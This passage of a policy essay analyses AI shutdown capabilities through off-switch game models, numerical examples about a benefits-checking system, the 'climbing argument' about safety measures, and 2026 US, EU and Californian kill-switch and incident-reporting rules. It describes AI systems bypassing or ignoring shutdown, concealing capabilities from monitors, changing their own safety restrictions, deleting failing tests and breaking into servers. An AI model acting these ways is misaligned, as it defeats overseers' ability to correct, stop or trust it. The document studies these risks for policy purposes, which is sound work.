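So far, the checker has had no influence over whether the agency stops it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an AI system would have reason to leave its own off switch working. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

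Suppose an AI agent at the benefits agency is considering cancelling a batch of payments that look fraudulent. Cancelling them has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, so acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the official in charge knows which case it is, waiting for the official's decision is worth 6 on average, because the official would allow a good cancellation and block a bad one. An agent that has the same goals as the official should therefore wait, even if it is fairly confident that it is right.

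The mathematics is the same as for undeveloped land. Waiting yields E[max(U, 0)] and deciding alone yields max(E[U], 0), which is never larger. All of the gain comes from what the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human whose choice is unrelated to U to a bolt of lightning. The robot learns nothing from being switched off by lightning and gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to it. They also give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

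If the official makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, waiting is still worth 4. Waiting is better than acting at once as long as the error rate is below 40%.

In this game the human decides before the action, as an official does when approving a payment, whereas most of the stops in earlier sections came after it. If the official learns whether a cancellation was justified only after making it, the decision can't depend on U. The official then chooses what to stop no better than a lightning strike would, and the switch has no value for a single irreversible act.

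When an act is repeated, a switch can keep most of its value even if the official learns the act's effects late. Suppose the agent would cancel a similar batch every year for five years, all with the same result, and the official learns after the first year whether the cancellations do good. The first year is worth 2 and each later year is worth 6, for a total of 26. The total would be 10 without a switch and 30 with knowledge from the start. Late knowledge therefore keeps four fifths of the switch's value here, because the result of the first batch predicts the results of the next four. The same reasoning applies to the benefits checker, whose early mistakes predict its later ones, but not to an agent that deletes a database once or publishes private records.

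The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Always asking the user gives an average payoff of 1. The best plan raises this to 1.75. The assistant runs code for the older system without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about code for the newer system, which could crash the computer. So an assistant may do better by sometimes bypassing the off switch, even if it shares the user's aims and the user is perfectly rational.

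Garber and colleagues prove that if either the human or the assistant knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less often. A regulator who wants systems that accept shutdown therefore can't assume that better-informed officials will be enough.

All this assumes that the AI system correctly understands what it is trying to learn about human wishes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which it may not. The system has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses the sign of part of its objective. In half of those cases, the error leads it to ignore a shutdown instruction and do 50 units of damage, when the most it could gain for the human is 2. No instructions from the human can make the system worth running.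 If the programmers instead build in a shutdown that the system obeys without weighing whether it should, the human can get an expected value of 0.9, unless the system avoids the situations in which the shutdown works.

Carey's objection seems right for a stop capability. People want one mainly for when everything else has failed, and by then the system may also misunderstand its own goals.

### Whether a stop makes operators more careful

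The formula takes p as given, but operators may behave differently if a system can be stopped. A company that expects to lose its product if the product does harm has a reason to test it more thoroughly before launch. This is an argument from incentives rather than a measured effect.

If greater care lowered p from 0.1 to 0.08, the total expected harm, counting both wrong penalties and delayed payments, would drop from 3,750 cases to 3,060, about the same reduction as from stopping six months sooner. Yet the formula's value for the capability would drop from 2,250 to 1,740, because there would be fewer harmful checkers to stop. Judging a switch by how often people use it therefore undervalues a switch that leads people to take more care.

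Deterrence depends on the gap between q, the chance that a harmful checker is stopped, and f, the chance that a harmless one is. With the original numbers, these are 60% and 5%, so companies have a reason to be careful. If officials stopped harmless checkers half the time, a careful company would gain little from its care. The threat of being stopped may also encourage companies to hide problems instead of fixing them. If concealment cut q from 0.6 to 0.5, the ability to stop checkers would be worth 420 fewer cases, a loss of more than half of what deterrence had added.

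### The climbing argument

Being able to stop an AI could also make people less careful, or at least more ambitious. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go much further and argue that safety measures may make an AI catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would fall further.

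Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Together these claims imply that people should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so their argument isn't about benefits checkers. They also exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

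The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the climber is certain to fall from 10 feet without chalk, and with it she either falls from 30 feet or reaches the top. If harm is proportional to height, using chalk is a mistake only if her chance of falling with it is above one in three. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety work always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve as the possible damage grows. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain, and Cappelen and colleagues also allow that a superintelligent system might ignore humanity.

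A stop capability also fits the second premise badly. It mostly limits the damage once something has gone wrong, so it is more like a mat on the ground than like chalk, which delays a climber's fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind unless they speed up the development of more powerful systems. They also admit that handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up and give her something to grab as she falls, could be a great idea.

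Later failures matter as well as the first. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times worse, but it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. According to the paper, the AI case is less clear, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and because systems that seem safe may attract funding and bring the final disaster forward.

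Cappelen and Hawthorne developed the first of those points with Simon Goldstein, arguing that preventing accidents may remove the warning shots that would build support for a ban on dangerous research. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. Accidents might also fail to build that support, since companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable glitch, and the systems that matter most might behave well until it is too late. A stop also leaves more of a warning than prevention does. In the agency's case, 12,000 people have already received wrong penalties when it switches off its checker at month 12, and everyone can see why it had to act.

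The third premise is the serious one for a stop capability, because the option value described earlier gives operators a rational reason to do more. Suppose the checker's benefits are worth 5,000 cases. Without a stop capability, its expected harm is 6,000 cases, a tenth of 60,000, so the agency doesn't launch it. With the original capability, the expected harm falls to 3,750, so the agency launches it. The stop capability has therefore raised expected harm from zero to 3,750 cases, though the benefits still outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off in aviation, where checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes but the benefits of air travel are far greater. Claimants could fairly object that they bear the harm while the agency gets most of the benefits.

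If harm and stopping costs both grow in proportion to the number of claims, then with the same numbers the agency could make the checker 1.6 times as large before expected harm returned to the 6,000 it would be with no switch. With a stop at month 6 and a q of 0.8, the limit is 2.9 times. So even if the third premise is true, a stop can still reduce harm as long as operators expand by less than the limit.

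The greater danger is that operators overrate the switch. Suppose they believe they have the better capability and make the checker 2.9 times as large, but they have the original capability. Expected harm is then nearly 11,000 cases, almost twice what it would be if they had no switch and had kept the checker small. A regulator can guard against this by requiring a drill before each expansion. In the drill, the agency would have to find a planted fault and actually switch the checker off.

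## How shutdown laws treat harm already done

A shutdown law sets some of the model's quantities before anyone knows which system will do harm. Its trigger determines how much must happen before officials may order a stop, and its deadlines limit parts of the stop lag L. It may also require officials to weigh the stopping cost C, or require someone to repair the harm that remains after a stop.

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and that Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends. If it doesn't pass by early January, it lapses and will have to be reintroduced.

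### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill applies to a company that offers an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and built it with computing power worth more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules for these companies. The rules must require each company to keep the technical ability to stop its system running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely.

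Before the department can order a stop, the Secretary of Homeland Security has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these counts:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
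- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions

Only the deaths and the economic damage are a stock of harm. The other triggers can occur before anybody is hurt, so officials do not always have to wait for victims. But the bill still requires a trigger to have already occurred, and a well-founded fear that one is about to occur is not enough.

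Some of the bill's supporters describe it more broadly. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in a list of measures that the department must consider requiring of companies. The government itself can order a stop only in response to an incident.

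The same announcement presents the bill as a response to the intrusion into Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill probably would not have authorised an order in either case. Officials forced the June withdrawal because researchers had found a way round a model's safeguards, and such a weakness is probably not a covered incident until a system does something as a result. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes this exclusion and adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill is about systems offered to third parties. The department's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The bill doesn't define "other structured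 testing", so the dispute could be hard to settle.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but there is no limit on the detection lag before that. For concealment, this lag could be very long, because a company can't report what its monitoring has missed. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials, and only eight of the 40 were caught every time.

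The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision. Once the company receives the order, it has to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried it out, and the department verifies this by audit or inspection. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, so it doesn't add to the stop lag. If a company discovers a technical defect that puts it in breach of the law, such as a broken shutdown switch, it has 30 days to fix it before the defect counts as a violation.

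An order binds only the company concerned. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a cloud or network provider, or some other organisation that neither developed nor owns the system, may have technical control over a kill switch. If the company can't reach the hardware, officials would need some other legal power. Colgan and colleagues found the same problem with electricity.

A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. If it earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the system, its average daily earnings from the system would exceed the maximum fine, so the fine alone might not persuade it to comply. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

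**Dependence.** When the department writes the rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system down or moving the services that rely on it to a backup or an earlier version. These requirements bring C, the harm the stop would do, into the general rules but not into individual orders. An order has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which concerns the harm the system is doing. A court might decide that a proportionate order must also take C into account, but the bill doesn't require it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that the bill raised worries about business continuity.

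The company must tell operators and users about the order and how it may affect them, as far as practicable. It has no duty to tell third parties harmed by the system about the harm, or to compensate them. If the bill covered the benefits checker, the company would have to notify the agency but not the claimants.

One clause could indirectly help with repair by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what the system did. Investigators could use these to find the victims. But under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit, which could make compensation harder to win. The victims of Robodebt, for example, won their larger settlement after the Royal Commission published thousands of documents.

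### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 borrows its approach from product safety law. A checker that a public authority uses to grant or reclaim benefits counts as high-risk under the Act. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement takes some account of C, since a system that halts halfway through a payment run could do new harm.

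Article 3 defines two wider kinds of stop. Withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that have it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Suppose a supplier has sold the checker to ten agencies and is about to sell it to ten more. A withdrawal keeps the flow at 10,000 wrong penalties a month instead of letting it rise to 20,000, and a recall brings it to zero. Neither removes the penalties people have already received.

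If a supplier has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. This duty applies even if nobody has been harmed, so it can begin much earlier than an order under the American bill. If the supplier does nothing, Article 79 lets the authorities order the same measures and give it at most 15 working days to comply.

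Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims or amount of money, so a wrongful penalty might qualify even if nobody died.

None of these articles requires past decisions to be reopened. Correcting a system under Article 20 means changing what it will do next. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, which may help claimants appeal and so raise the healing rate, but each claimant has to request one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, offers compensation for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm.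 It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a claimant who became ill because of a wrong penalty might have a claim under it, but one who only lost money would not.

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to systems like the checker from August 2026, but the EU has moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Article 73 wasn't postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those are in the postponed chapter, so the article probably has little effect until those rules apply. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in use, unless the design changes significantly. A checker launched in December 2026 could run for 44 months and wrongly penalise 44,000 people before these duties applied to it.

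The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### What a reporting deadline costs

Two American states have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California also lets the public report incidents, which could shorten the delay when a company has missed a problem or kept quiet about it.

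Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody may therefore go unreported. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to several such break-ins with an executive order on 18 September. In it, he asked state agencies how to widen reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require a kill switch, an idea from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

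In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system. Companies would have to show that they can shut their models down, and the deadline for reporting a critical incident would drop from 15 days to 48 hours.

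How much those 13 days matter depends on the flow. If the flow is h people a day when the company becomes aware of the harm, and nobody acts until the report arrives r days later, a constant flow harms h × r people in the meantime. If the flow doubles every D days, the number is:

h × (D / ln 2) × (2^(r/D) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. The table uses the checker's starting flow, about 33 people a day, and a doubling time of three days.

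| Time to report | Where it applies | Harmed, constant flow | Harmed, flow doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | SB 53, imminent threat | 33 | 37 |
| 48 hours | California's proposal; EU, critical infrastructure | 67 | 85 |
| 72 hours | RAISE Act | 100 | 144 |
| 10 days | EU, deaths | 333 | 1,310 |
| 15 days | AI Kill Switch Act; SB 53; EU, other serious incidents | 500 | 4,470 |

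With a constant flow, the checker harms 500 people during a 15-day wait, less than 1% of the 60,000 it would penalise over its life. With the growing flow, it harms about nine times as many, and by the fifteenth day it is harming more than 1,000 people a day. Cutting the wait to 48 hours spares about 430 people in the constant case and 4,390 in the growing one. A single 15-day deadline for every kind of incident therefore suits slow harms but is much too long for harms that spread.

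These figures are a worst case, since a company can stop its own system on the first day and report later. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is far stricter than any of these laws. According to Axios, staff must pause an agent unless they can dismiss the alert in that time, and fifteen days is 720 times as long. The legal deadline matters most when a company hesitates, or when other organisations need the warning to protect themselves.

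A shorter reporting deadline also doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident. In the Medicare breach, the Australian government heard about it after 83 days. A 15-day deadline would have cut that by 14 days, and a 48-hour deadline would have cut it by 27.

Another bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could prevent states from shortening their deadlines. As introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no bill text had followed. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a kill switch bill from Representative Kean and to a Senate bill, S. 5417. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled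 by the super intelligences* that the British government in September rejected calls for a kill switch.

### How much harm has to come first

Requiring damage before a shutdown gives everyone legal certainty. A court can count deaths and estimate losses, but it would struggle to establish that a model concealed an "intention". The bill's definition of loss of control is also very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and on a literal reading that is enough for an order. Charles (2026) objects in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The proportionality requirement and the right to go to court make that an exaggeration, but it has some force against the triggers that need no damage and very little against a trigger such as ten deaths.

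Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a related criticism of the Californian and federal proposals. It argues that writing a shutdown power into law is easy, but that officials also need to know what evidence triggers the power and who may act. Otherwise, they will spend the first days of an emergency arguing about their authority.

Waiting for damage also prevents mistaken stops. The 100 agencies in the previous section could stop a checker at month 12 if it set off an alarm. If the law instead made them wait for ten deaths, they could not stop a harmful checker until month 20, since each causes one death every two months, as in the earlier example. Waiting would rule out mistaken stops and save an average of 270 cases per agency. But each justified stop would prevent 40,000 wrong penalties instead of 48,000, and because dependence grows in the meantime,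 it would delay 10,000 payments instead of 6,000. Its net benefit would fall from 42,000 cases to 30,000. Since the agencies stop an average of six harmful checkers between them, the loss averages 720 cases per agency. With these numbers, the agencies should act on the alarm. If more than about 13% of harmless checkers set off an alarm, instead of 5%, the agencies would do better to wait.

The objection to damage-based triggers is that no one may act until the stock of harm has built up, and ten deaths cannot be undone. A fixed threshold also works badly for very slow or very fast harms. If each wrong penalty costs a claimant $1,000, the checker does $1 million of damage a month and is retired at month 60 after doing $60 million, short of the bill's $100 million threshold. Officials could rely on the deaths at month 20 only if they could prove that the checker caused them and that deaths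 spread over 20 months count as a single incident. Knight Capital, by contrast, lost $100 million in about ten minutes and the remaining $360 million in the next 35, before three government officials could have consulted one another.

A damage threshold works better when a harm passes it early and then continues. Robodebt took an average of about A$14 million a month from its victims. At that rate, it would have passed A$100 million within seven months, with 45 months still to run. But the threshold would have worked only if someone had counted the money as damage, and the government running the scheme thought it was collecting debts.

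Several people in the American debate want the law to act earlier. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, says, "We can't wait until Americans are harmed to act." It would grade models by hazard, as the US does with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and place independent examiners inside the companies. That could prevent harm from the first month, but someone would have to judge the hazard correctly without evidence from past harm.

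Lieu argues that the bill is urgent because harm has already begun, with advanced models hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supports the bill for a different reason. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says, arguing that developers who can shut down their agents will release them sooner and use them where more is at stake. Beall offers this as a point in the bill's favor, but it is also the effect that Cappelen and colleagues fear from safety measures.

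Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommend fitting the intervention to the incident, and they don't propose a threshold. Disconnecting one chip disrupts far less than disconnecting a data centre, and a more serious incident may justify more disruption. The evidence required could also depend on how disruptive the intervention is. Officials could order a cap on a system's use when there is a credible risk, but a full shutdown only after an incident. The American bill lists most of the milder measures, but doesn't let the government order any until an incident has occurred. For the benefits checker, a cap that halved the flow of harm from month 3 would spare 8,500 people by month 20, when the tenth death would allow a full shutdown. The cap would also delay some correct payments.
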